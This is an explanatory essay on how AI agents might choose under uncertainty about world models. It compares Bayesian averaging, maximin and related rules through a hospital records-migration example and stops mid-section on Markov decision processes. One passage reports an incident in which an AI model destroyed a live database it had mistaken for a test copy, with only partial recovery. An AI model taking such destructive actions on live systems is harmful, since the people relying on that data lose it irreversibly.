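# Should AI agents act safely under every plausible world model or on average across them?

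## The problem and the example used throughout

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome of a choice is uncertain. The one choosing, called the agent, may be a person, a government or a computer program. In the simplest problems, the agent knows how likely each outcome is and only has to weigh the outcomes against one another. The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know which model of its environment is true. Several models fit everything it has seen, and an action that looks excellent under one looks ruinous under another. The agent still has to choose, even if it chooses to leave things as they are.

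Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for this situation. An agent can average over the plausible world models, guard against the worst of them, limit how far its choice could fall short of the best one, or choose the action that tolerates the most error in its best guess. The choice of rule now matters in practice because AI agents carry out long tasks on live computer systems, where some mistakes are permanent. The rule an agent follows affects how often it acts and what happens when its best guess is wrong.

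### World models and untried actions

A *world model* is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each outcome for each thing the agent might do. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds and try out actions there first. The term now covers very different systems, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. For decisions, it is enough to use the narrow sense in the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), in which the model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.

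Suppose an AI agent manages a hospital's scheduling records, and the hospital has bought a new system to hold them. The agent can migrate the records now, migrate them in stages, or leave them alone. It considers three world models plausible. In model 1, the two systems are compatible. In model 2, there will be minor clashes, such as double-booked rooms, that staff can fix by hand. In model 3, the old records contain a hidden fault that is harmless in the old system but would spread if the records were migrated.

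The agent cannot learn which of these models is true from years of logs, because the records have stayed where they were every day so far, and all three models make the same predictions for a day on which nobody migrates anything. Their predictions differ only for actions nobody has tried. Econometricians call this an identification problem, which Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, define as a problem of inference that does not diminish as the sample grows. Only a different kind of data or an added assumption will reduce it.

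Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, work this out exactly for a simple environment in which the next state is Az + Ba plus noise, where z is the current state and a is the action. Suppose the agent has always followed a fixed rule, a = Kz. Then the next state was always (A + BK)z plus noise, so the data determine only the sum A + BK. Suppose also that A, B and K are single numbers, K = 1, and the measured sum is 0.8. One model has A = 0.5 and B = 0.3, so doing nothing would halve the state. Another has A = 0.8 and B = 0, so the action has no effect. Both models fit every past observation equally well.

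Some variety in past behaviour helps, but large errors remain possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the agent's past actions varied around its habit with standard deviation σ, a predictor whose excess error on past behaviour is δ can have an error of δ/σ² on more varied actions. At σ = 0.1, that is a hundredfold increase. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, not how large a typical well-fitting model's error is. In their simulations, which kept the same linear dynamics, models trained on actions with no variation were accurate for habitual actions but very inaccurate for others. Planning errors nearly vanished once past actions varied enough.

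Predictors that choose no actions have a milder form of this problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents training procedures that produce many predictors that score equally well on held-out test data but behave very differently in use. Its examples include models that estimate clinical risk from health records.

Even a capable agent can have a wrong model of rare events, which are where hidden faults show up. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that reliably achieves goals made of many successive steps must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices. The error in each probability P is at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))), where n is the number of steps in the goals the agent can handle and δ is its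 failure rate relative to a perfect agent. With n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound on the error is 0.1 for an event with probability 0.5 and about 0.02 for an event with probability 0.01. The second bound is twice the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't rule out a very competent agent that treats the event as impossible. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which excludes *traps*, states from which there is no recovery.

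The obvious way to learn about an untried action is to try it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Dual-Frontier* that passive records can be useless even for explaining a failure. They construct environments that produce identical records over any number of episodes, even though the agent's world model causes the loss in some and its decision rule causes it in others. The model may be exact about everything the agent has done and ambiguous only about what it has not done, and intervention can supply the missing information. For the hospital, though, intervening means running the migration itself. Rehearsing on a copy of the records would be safer, provided the agent really is working on the copy. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-news report, describes an incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a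 live database for the test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

### Chance, ignorance and the payoff table

Even an agent that knew which model was true could not be sure of the result, since a power cut can interrupt a transfer between compatible systems. Statisticians call this kind of chance within a model aleatoric uncertainty, and they call ignorance about which model is true epistemic uncertainty. The same probability can describe either kind, but with different consequences. Suppose ten hospitals migrate with the same software and each faces a 5 percent risk of disaster. If the risks are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one hospital suffers a disaster and almost no chance that all ten do. If the 5 percent is instead the probability that all ten share a fault, there is a 5 percent chance that they all suffer a disaster and a 95 percent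 chance that none does. Inspecting the records might also reveal a fault before anyone migrates, but it would not help predict a power cut.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too coarse for machine learning and has caused confusion, and that measures of uncertainty should be based on the decision at hand and its losses. Decision rules need only a simpler distinction, between the probabilities inside a model and the weights across models. Averaging, maximin and minimax regret all average over chance inside each model, but they differ in how they handle uncertainty about which model is correct.

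In the hospital example, each action has one value under each model, averaged over chance outcomes. Values range from 0 for a ruined schedule to 100 for a clean migration.

| Action | Model 1: compatible | Model 2: minor clashes | Model 3: hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate now | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Migrate in stages | 75 | 65 | 20 |
| Leave alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| *Posterior probability* | *0.80* | *0.15* | *0.05* |

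The last row is the agent's *posterior*, the probabilities it gives the models after seeing the data. The agent computes it by multiplying each model's *prior*, the probability it gave that model before seeing the data, by the likelihood of the data under that model, then rescaling the results to sum to one. The hospital's own logs are equally likely under all three models, so they cannot have changed the probabilities. The gap between 0.80 and 0.05 must come from the prior or from other data, perhaps the vendor's documentation or migrations at other hospitals.

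An agent can discard dominated actions before it chooses a decision rule. One action weakly *dominates* another if it does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. Suppose the agent could also migrate now without taking a backup, with values of 95, 50 and 0 under the three models. Migrating now with a backup dominates that action. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus among researchers that a decision maker should drop dominated actions when finding them takes no effort, but researchers disagree about how to choose among the rest. Each action in the table is the best one under some model, so none is dominated, and the following three rules each pick a different action. Bayesian averaging, which takes the highest expected value under the posterior, picks "now". Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest shortfall from the best available action, picks "stages".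 Maximin, which maximizes the worst-case value, picks "leave alone".

### When the probabilities or the models are in doubt

The table gives a precise posterior, but the evidence in real cases seldom justifies one. The vendor may put the chance of a hidden fault at 0.01 while the records staff put it at 0.20, with no series of similar cases to settle the disagreement. Policy analysts speak of *deep uncertainty* when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the right probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which there are no good grounds to assign probabilities at all. Dominitz and Manski treat the two terms as synonyms, and in practice they overlap heavily, but disagreement between parties can make uncertainty deep even when each party is sure of its own numbers. An agent that will not choose between the vendor's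 estimate and the staff's can keep both, and every probability between them, as a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief.

An agent can also be Knightian about some things and Bayesian about others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, describes handling both kinds of uncertainty as a key challenge. For human behaviour, which is hard to model both accurately and intelligibly, it suggests listing possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, then seeking a guarantee that holds for each one. The hospital's agent might likewise assign a probability to a disk failure but not to what a tired receptionist does with a duplicate entry.

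All of this assumes that the true model is on the agent's list. This assumption, called *realizability*, may well fail. Perhaps the pharmacy's software reads the old records directly every night and will stop working once they move. None of the three models includes the pharmacy, and since their probabilities sum to one, the agent gives that possibility no probability. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call the assumption "often questionable". They therefore distinguish ambiguity, which is doubt about which model on the list is right, from misspecification, which is doubt about whether any of them is. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) treats the difference as one of attitude, with the decision maker willing to commit to the list as adequate in the long run under ambiguity but not under misspecification.

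Safety theorems also depend on realizability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on the probability of harm that require the true theory to have a prior above zero. The paper notes that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories closest to it. This helps somewhat, but closeness is measured on the data the agent has been collecting, which may include nothing about the pharmacy.

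### Which models count, and what the rule is for

Arguments about cautious agents often treat two questions as one: which models belong in the *plausible set*, the models the agent still takes seriously, and how to combine the values those models assign to each action. Dominitz and Manski separate these questions and place intelligence in the first. They call using too small a set incredible certitude, and using one so large that it ignores credible information nihilism. The size of the set alone can change which action looks rational. If the agent drops model 3 from the table as too improbable, "leave alone" is worth 40 under both remaining models, less than either kind of migration, so it is dominated and an agent using any of the rules above would reject it. Dropping the model does not make the agent bolder in how it combines the models that remain.

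A critic might object that a worst-case agent will never act, because some far-fetched model rates every action as unsafe. That objection is about which models are on the list, and a stricter test of plausibility may resolve it. Another critic might say that a model with probability 0.05 should not count as much as one with probability 0.80. This objection is about how the agent combines the models, so a plausibility test resolves it only if it happens to exclude the less probable model.

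Bengio and colleagues illustrate the second question with a committee whose members' theories fit the data equally well, where one unknown member is right. If the committee averages its estimates of harm and the correct member is in the minority, the average can be far too low. The highest estimate is a safe upper bound because it can never be lower than the correct member's, but using it lets the most alarmed member set the figure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic AI that would assess risks for people and for other systems, uses both ideas within a few paragraphs. When two explanations are equally good and one predicts harm, it recommends averaging the probability of harm across them rather than arbitrarily betting on one. It then endorses rejecting an action even if it is dangerous under only some sufficiently plausible readings of a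 safety rule, which can block an action that averaging would approve.

A rule can serve as the agent's *objective* or as a *constraint*. An objective ranks all the actions, while a constraint rejects some and leaves the choice among the rest to something else. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes this distinction between a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a safety specification, which states a property the system must satisfy, such as never taking an action that leads to a person being harmed. A *guardrail* is a constraint that blocks a proposed action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

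Worst-case reasoning has very different effects as an objective and as a constraint. An agent with maximin as its objective applies it to every decision, even the order in which it sends appointment reminders. If worst-case reasoning is only a constraint, and the constraint covers only harm to patients, the agent can send reminders in whatever order works best on average, and the constraint restricts only the migration. But somebody then has to define harm separately from value. The table gives only values, so we can't tell from it whether the 20 for a staged migration under model 3 means a week of annoyance or a missed operation.

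An agent under a constraint also needs a default action for when the constraint blocks every proposal. The hospital example favors caution because leaving the records alone is worth 40 under every model. If the old system were close to failing, refusing to migrate would also put patients at risk, so the agent could not assume that inaction was safe.

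## Averaging over the models

Under *Bayesian averaging*, an agent takes the action with the highest expected value. The expected value of an action a is Σ P(m | data) × V(a, m), summed over the world models m, where P(m | data) is the model's posterior probability and V(a, m) is what the action is worth if that model is true. For the hospital's agent, migrating now is worth 0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 0 = 89. Migrating in stages is worth 70.75 and leaving the records alone is worth 40, so the agent migrates now.

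The agent would choose differently only if it thought the hidden fault far more likely. If model 2 stays at 0.15 and model 3 has probability p, model 1 has probability 0.85 − p. "Now" is then worth 94 − 100p and "stages" is worth 73.5 − 55p. "Stages" overtakes "now" when p reaches about 0.46, and "leave alone" overtakes "stages" at about 0.61. So this agent would run the full migration even if it put the chance of a hidden fault at 45 percent.

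That sounds reckless, partly because of the values in the table. A ruined schedule is only 40 points worse than keeping the old system, while a clean migration is 60 points better. If a ruined schedule means missed operations, few hospitals would accept those proportions. If "now" is instead worth −1000 under model 3 and every other value stays the same, its average value is 94 − 1100p, and the agent switches to "stages" once p exceeds about 2 percent. At the original posterior of 0.05, "now" is worth 39, slightly less than doing nothing, and the agent migrates in stages. Averaging is a cautious rule when the values reflect the true size of the losses, and the Golden Handcuffs agent, described later, gets its caution this way.

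Averaging also makes planning simple. Suppose the agent can inspect a sample of the records before choosing, and the inspection has ten possible results. A complete plan names an action for each result, so with three actions there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) plans. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves that the agent doesn't have to compare them all. If it waits for the result, updates its probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected value, it follows the plan that was best before the inspection.

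### Savage's axioms

The best-known argument for averaging comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1954. Its premise is that a rational agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, which Savage called postulates:

- **P1.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive: if it prefers f to g and g to h, it prefers f to h.
- **P2.** If two acts have the same result in some event, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what that result is.
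- **P3.** The agent's preference between two outcomes does not depend on the event in which they would occur.
- **P4.** Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- **P5.** The agent is not indifferent among all outcomes.
- **P6.** There is a way to divide the possibilities so finely that changing an act's result in any one part never reverses a strict preference.

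Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey his seven postulates behaves as if it assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and ranked acts by expected utility. Anyone who rejects averaging therefore has to reject at least one of the postulates. The seventh matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

The usual candidate is P2. Savage motivated it with a story about a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage called this reasoning the *sure-thing principle*. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) shows that, given P1, P2 is equivalent to one version of this principle: if an agent weakly prefers act f to act g in each of several cases that cover all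 the possibilities, it weakly prefers f to g overall. An agent that keeps P1 and gives up P2 will therefore sometimes weakly prefer f to g in every case but prefer g to f overall.

Maximin violates P2. Suppose the vendor promises to compensate the hospital for a hidden fault, so that either kind of migration is worth 70 under model 3. The worst value is then 60 for "now" and 65 for "stages", so a maximin agent strictly prefers "stages". If the vendor withdraws the promise and both are worth 0 under model 3, the agent becomes indifferent between them. Its preference changes even though the two actions are equal under model 3 both with and without the promise.

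Savage's theorem has a limited conclusion even for someone who accepts every postulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that the probabilities and utilities in the theorem need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might describe its reasoning better. The postulates also don't restrict where the probabilities come from. An agent could satisfy all of them while giving model 3 a probability of one in a billion for a reason unrelated to the evidence, such as the vendor's logo.

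### Undominated rules and priors

The statistician Abraham Wald started from a weaker premise, that an agent should not use a dominated rule. Statisticians call a rule *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. Rougier proves a version of Wald's *complete class theorem* for a finite list of models, in which a rule is admissible if and only if it maximizes expected value under some prior that gives every model a positive probability.

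We can see why by leaving out model 2 and plotting each action as a point, with its value under model 1 on the horizontal axis and its value under model 3 on the vertical axis. "Now" is at (100, 0), "stages" at (75, 20) and "leave alone" at (40, 40). The agent can also choose by lottery, and a lottery between two actions lies on the straight line between their points, so everything the agent can achieve lies in the triangle with these three corners. The undominated points are those on its upper right edge. For any given prior, points with equal expected value lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the prior, and the best action lies on the highest such line that touches the triangle. As the prior changes, the slope changes and the best action moves along the same upper right edge.

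In this two-model version, "stages" is the best choice when the probability of model 3 is between about 0.56 and 0.64. If "stages" were worth only 15 under model 3, no prior would make it the best choice, because a lottery with a 60 percent chance of "now" and a 40 percent chance of "leave alone" would do better under both models. The lottery would be worth 16 under model 3 and 76 under the other model, compared with 15 and 75 for "stages".

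The theorem is more compelling when one agent makes several choices. For example, the agent might run two identical hospitals without knowing whether their records have a fault, which either both share or neither has. It leaves the first alone, as if model 3 were likely, and migrates the second now, as if model 3 were unlikely. Its total is 140 under model 1 and 40 under model 3. No single prior supports this pair of choices, and staging both migrations dominates it, with totals of 150 and 40.

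The theorem settles much less about a single choice. "Leave alone", the action maximin picks, is also the best action for anyone who gives model 3 a probability above 0.64, so admissibility does not favour averaging with the hospital's own posterior over maximin. Rougier also warns that an admissible rule need not dominate a given inadmissible one, so knowing some admissible rule is not by itself a reason to switch to it. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that Wald's theorems depend on strong assumptions of compactness and continuity when there are infinitely many models, and it restores the link between admissibility and averaging by using infinitesimals.

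### The argument from exploitability

Another defence of averaging is that agents who don't do it can be led into a certain loss of money. Suppose an agent prefers "now" to "stages", "stages" to "leave alone", and "leave alone" to "now". A consultant could charge it a small fee for each switch to a plan it prefers, until it was back at its original plan with less money. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a *money pump*.

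Some writers on AI have turned this into a prediction. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs their argument from four axioms. Unlike Savage's, these axioms concern prospects whose probabilities the agent already has. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two prospects, and transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same. Continuity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C. An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility.

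The argument then needs three premises, all of which Bales rejects: that violating any of the axioms makes an agent exploitable, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not be exploitable, and that knowing an AGI acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

The premise about exploitability fails for continuity. Consider an agent that will not accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. It will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10 percent or one in a trillion. That may be a poor use of a penny, but the agent gets a lower risk in return, so there is no guaranteed loss and no money pump. A cautious agent with an absolute ban on some harm behaves this way. Whether the premise holds for completeness is disputed. Bales cites Elliott Thornley's claim that no exploitability argument for completeness works for AGI. But Thornley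 is asking whether an AGI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility, while Bales is asking only how to model its behaviour, and suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose.

On whether AGI will avoid exploitation, Bales points out that company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member's own preferences are circular. A money pump also needs an exploiter who knows the agent's preferences and has the right goods to trade, and such an exploiter could usually cheat the agent more easily by lying. Making an agent's preferences fully coherent takes computation and training effort that could go into other abilities. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits.

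The premise about prediction fails because the theory fits any behaviour. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might value an apple more at the end than at the start. The theory rules nothing out until someone makes a definite claim about what the agent values.

Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that pressure to be competent will push AGI towards expected utility maximization, especially in situations that are common or where exploitation is a real danger. That is a claim about what AI systems will be like. A designer deciding how an agent should choose could still count exploitability as a defect, but would need a further argument to conclude that the agent should average over world models. Bales assumes the agent has probabilities, and under deep uncertainty the question is whether it should have them.

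### Ellsberg's urn

The most famous objection to Savage involves an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the player chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
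| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose I over II and IV over III. No probabilities can explain both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black, while preferring IV to III implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more likely than red. These choices violate P2, because the two bets in each pair pay the same amount on yellow, and the pairs differ only in that amount.

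Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that this was not a mistake. He put such choices to leading decision theorists and gave them time to reflect, and several, including Savage, kept their answers after seeing the conflict with the axioms. Ellsberg proposed that people who distrust their probabilities act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. That would favor bet I, which wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mix, over bet II, which might have no chance. It would also favor bet IV, which wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix, over bet III, which might win only 1/3 of the time.

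Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, replied with an argument about a coin toss. Option A is to toss a coin and take bet I on heads and bet IV on tails. Option B is to take bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should apparently prefer A to B. But whichever colour is drawn, both options give an even chance of $100. Ellsberg answered that adding the coin changes the problem, because it removes the ambiguity that people were avoiding.

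Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, object that treating such choices as rational also means accepting sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and an aversion to information. The urn can illustrate the aversion to information. Suppose a player picks bet IV over bet III, and the dealer then offers to tell her, for free, whether the ball is yellow and to let her change her bet. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, she must choose between red and black, and someone who judges each bet by its worst mix now prefers red. That means switching to bet III, which she had rejected, so she has to refuse the information to be sure of keeping bet IV. An agent that averages never has a reason to turn down free information, because it can always ignore it.

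Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these implications reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The player refuses to listen because she foresees that the information would make her abandon a plan she now thinks best, not because she has misunderstood anything. This is a fair defence of a person playing cards, but it is less reassuring when the agent runs a hospital and the information it refuses could be an inspection report.

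### Where the probabilities come from

The biggest practical objection to averaging is that an agent needs a prior and may have no good way to choose one. Dominitz and Manski write that researchers commonly have little credible basis for a prior over the assumptions they might make about missing data. A popular answer in AI theory is to give simpler environments more weight. Dominitz and Manski reject this because the word "simple" is vague and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

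How much this disagreement matters depends on the payoffs. With the original table, the vendor's estimate of 0.01 for the hidden fault and the records staff's 0.20 are both far below the threshold of 0.46, so both parties should migrate now. If the loss is −1000, the threshold falls to about 0.02, which lies between the two estimates, so the choice depends on which one is used. With the vendor's estimate, "now" is worth 83 and "stages" about 73, but with the staff's estimate "now" is worth −126.

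Evidence can settle such a dispute if the models make different predictions about it. Suppose the agent can run tests on a copy of the records, and each test would reveal the fault half the time if it exists. After four clean tests, the staff's probability of a fault drops from 0.20 to about 0.015, and both parties favour migrating now. But more years of the hospital's own logs would not change either party's probability, since both models predict the same logs. Averaging is therefore most sensitive to the prior when an action is untried, which is also when people most want guidance. The section on mixed rules describes experiments that measure the effect of a wrong prior.

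Defenders of averaging answer that the other rules also rely on probabilities but leave them unstated. Anyone who picks "stages" when "now" could score −1000 is acting as if the fault had at least a 2 percent chance, and it's better to state that figure so others can challenge it. This is a good reason to calculate the threshold, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence about whether the true probability is above or below it.

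Very large stakes make the problem worse. If "now" is worth −L under model 3, the agent switches to "stages" at p = 20.5 / (45 + L). With L at a million the threshold is about two in 100,000, and with L at a billion it is about two in 100 million. Nobody can estimate the chance of a hidden fault that finely, so the choice depends on noise in the estimate. Huge gains distort the choice toward "now". If the agent gives a probability of 0.001 to a model in which migrating now is worth a million, that model alone adds 1000 to the score of "now", enough to outweigh most of the risks the agent considers.

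Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment. Bales replies that even an agent that gives infinite value to something need not pay, because the stranger may be lying and handing over £100 is plausibly not the best way to pursue infinite value. This may give the agent a reason to refuse the stranger, but it would still spend its £100 on whichever remote possibility looked most promising. A designer could instead put limits on the scale of value. Those limits would then determine much of what people expect the probabilities to determine. In the hospital example, changing the value of a failed migration from 0 to −1000 lowered the threshold from 46 percent to 2 percent.

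### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse and studied its size. Their simplest example has three options that are all truly worth 0. The agent's estimate of each is right on average, with random errors whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the agent can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With a thousand such options, the expected disappointment would be about 3.2, which is a concern for AI agents that search through many plans. The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of their simulations.

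The curse affects agents that take their estimates at face value, and Smith and Winkler's remedy is more Bayesian reasoning. The agent treats each estimate as evidence about the true value and adjusts it towards what it expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. Suppose the hospital's agent knows that actions of this sort are usually worth about 50, with a standard deviation of 20. It estimates 89 for "now", with an error standard deviation of 40 because nobody has tried it, and 70.75 for "stages", with an error standard deviation of 20. The corrected values are 57.8 and 60.4, so the agent prefers "stages". Here averaging makes the agent cautious about an untried action without any worst-case rule.

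How well the correction works depends on the prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, study the same bias in large online experiments, where a company launches the features that tested best. In a 2026 version of the paper, they simulate 10,000 experiments and keep only the statistically significant ones. The face-value estimates from these experiments are too high on average, while Bayesian estimates with the correct prior are not. They also warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when the data consist of selected winners.

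### When no model on the list is true

All the calculations so far assume realizability. Without it, more data can make an averaging agent confident and wrong. Suppose the agent is migrating the records in many small batches and considers two models, one in which 5 percent of batches cause a clash and one in which 50 percent do. The true rate is 20 percent. Each clash is ten times as likely under the second model, and each clean batch is 1.9 times as likely under the first. If the agent starts with equal odds and sees 20 clashes in 100 batches, it favours the 5 percent model by about 200 to 1. After 200 batches at the same rate, the odds are about 40,000 to 1, and the agent still expects only a quarter as many clashes as will occur.

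The posterior doesn't reveal this problem because it only compares the models with one another. A separate test would reveal it, because if the rate were 5 percent, the chance of seeing 20 or more clashes in 100 batches would be less than one in a million. An agent can run such a test alongside averaging, but only on predictions about things that have already happened. The test would not have revealed that the pharmacy's software depends on the old records, because no records had moved yet.

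The agent could also reserve some probability, say 0.10, for models it has not thought of, and scale down the rest. On the original table, "now" leads "stages" by 18.25 points under the listed models, or about 16.4 after scaling, so "stages" would have to lead by more than 164 points on average under the unlisted possibilities to change the choice. That is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100, so the agent can go ahead. If the unlisted possibilities include disasters worth −1000, the choice could change, but the agent has no model from which to work out whether it should. This difficulty is not special to averaging, since a maximin agent with the same three models would also have missed the pharmacy. Dominitz and Manski observe that decision theory as a whole deals with known unknowns.

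## Guarding against the worst plausible model

If the hospital's agent doesn't trust any set of weights for its three models, it can instead use *maximin*, a rule Wald developed between 1939 and 1950. The agent finds the lowest value each action has under any plausible model, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Formally, it chooses the action a that maximizes min V(a, m), where the minimum is over every world model m in the plausible set. The lowest values are 0 for "now", 20 for "stages" and 40 for "leave alone", so the agent leaves the records alone.

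Once the agent has decided which models are plausible, their probabilities don't affect its choice. Under the original posterior, the agent gives up 49 points on average by not migrating now. In return, its expected value is guaranteed to be at least 40 if one of the three models is true.

### The prior behind a worst-case choice

An agent that averages would make the same choice if it gave model 3 a probability above about 0.61, with model 2 still at 0.15. Statisticians call a prior *least favourable* if it makes the best achievable expected value as low as possible. "Leave alone" is worth 40 under every prior, so an averaging agent can always expect at least 40. Under the priors described above, it can expect no more than the 40 points that maximin guarantees, so those priors are all least favourable.

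These two figures are always equal if the lists of actions and models are finite and the agent can choose by lottery. Suppose the hospital rules out staging, only models 1 and 3 are plausible, and "leave alone" is worth 20 under model 1, because the hospital has paid for a system that would have worked. Without a lottery, the agent can guarantee only 20. If it migrates with probability 1/6, its expected value is 33.3 under either model. The least favourable prior gives model 3 a probability of 2/3, which makes both actions worth 33.3. A hospital might not accept this. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that randomizing leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain in settings such as health care.

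The least favourable prior changes with the payoffs, so it isn't a belief. This answers a defender of averaging who might conclude that maximin is just averaging with a pessimistic prior that nobody has defended. Suppose the vendor again promises compensation that makes either kind of migration worth 70 under model 3. Maximin now picks "stages", whose worst value is 65 under model 2, and the only least favourable prior gives model 2 a probability of 1. The agent now acts as if the hidden fault were impossible, although it previously acted as if the fault were likely and has learned nothing new about the records.

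### Worst cases over a set of probabilities

Wald's rule ignores whatever the agent knows about probabilities. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proposed a rule that uses this knowledge. The agent has a credal set C, which is a set of probability distributions over the models. It computes the expected value of each action under every distribution in C and ranks actions by their lowest expected value. The rule is the same as Bayesian averaging when C contains a single distribution, and the same as Wald's maximin when C contains every distribution over the models.

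Suppose the hospital's agent accepts any probability for the hidden fault between the vendor's 0.01 and the records staff's 0.20, with model 2 fixed at 0.15. "Now" is worth at least 74, "stages" at least 62.5 and "leave alone" 40, so the agent migrates now. If a failed migration is worth −1000, the lowest value of "now" drops to −126 and the agent picks "stages". This agent is much bolder than Wald's. In both cases it chooses what the records staff would choose by averaging, because their estimate gives the lowest values.

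The rule gives up part of Savage's P2. Gilboa and Schmeidler work in a framework that includes lotteries with known odds, where the counterpart of P2 is the independence axiom from the argument about exploitability, applied to acts. Under this axiom, mixing two acts with the same third act must not reverse a preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is constant, that is, worth the same however the uncertainty turns out.

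Gilboa and Schmeidler restrict the axiom because mixing acts can provide a hedge. Take an urn with 100 balls, each red or black in an unknown proportion. A $100 bet on either colour might have no chance of winning, but an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose the colour wins half the time whatever the urn contains. They also add an axiom, uncertainty aversion, under which an agent that is indifferent between two acts never considers a mixture of them worse than either. Mixing with a constant act provides no hedge, so it should not reverse a preference.

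Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem shows that an agent satisfies these two axioms, together with a complete and transitive ranking, continuity and monotonicity, exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set C. Monotonicity means that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, with a co-author, later derived the rule in a framework like Savage's, without lotteries. An agent can therefore make Ellsberg's choices and still rank everything consistently at a given moment. But the theorem derives C from the agent's preferences, so a designer can't use it to choose which probabilities C should contain.

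*Objective and Subjective Rationality* also defends using the worst case to settle choices that the evidence leaves open. It calls a choice objectively rational if the chosen act is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if the act's lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's. With the original table, "now" beats "stages" for any fault probability between 0.01 and 0.20, so choosing it is objectively rational and requires no pessimism. With a loss of −1000, "now" is better if the fault probability is below about 0.02 and "stages" is better if it is higher, so the evidence leaves the choice open and the worst case settles it.

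### Sequences of actions

Most agents act many times, and each action affects what they can do next. A *Markov decision process* describes such a problem with a list of states, the available actions, a reward r for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knows the probabilities can calculate the value v(s) of each state from the values of the states that may follow it, using the Bellman equation:

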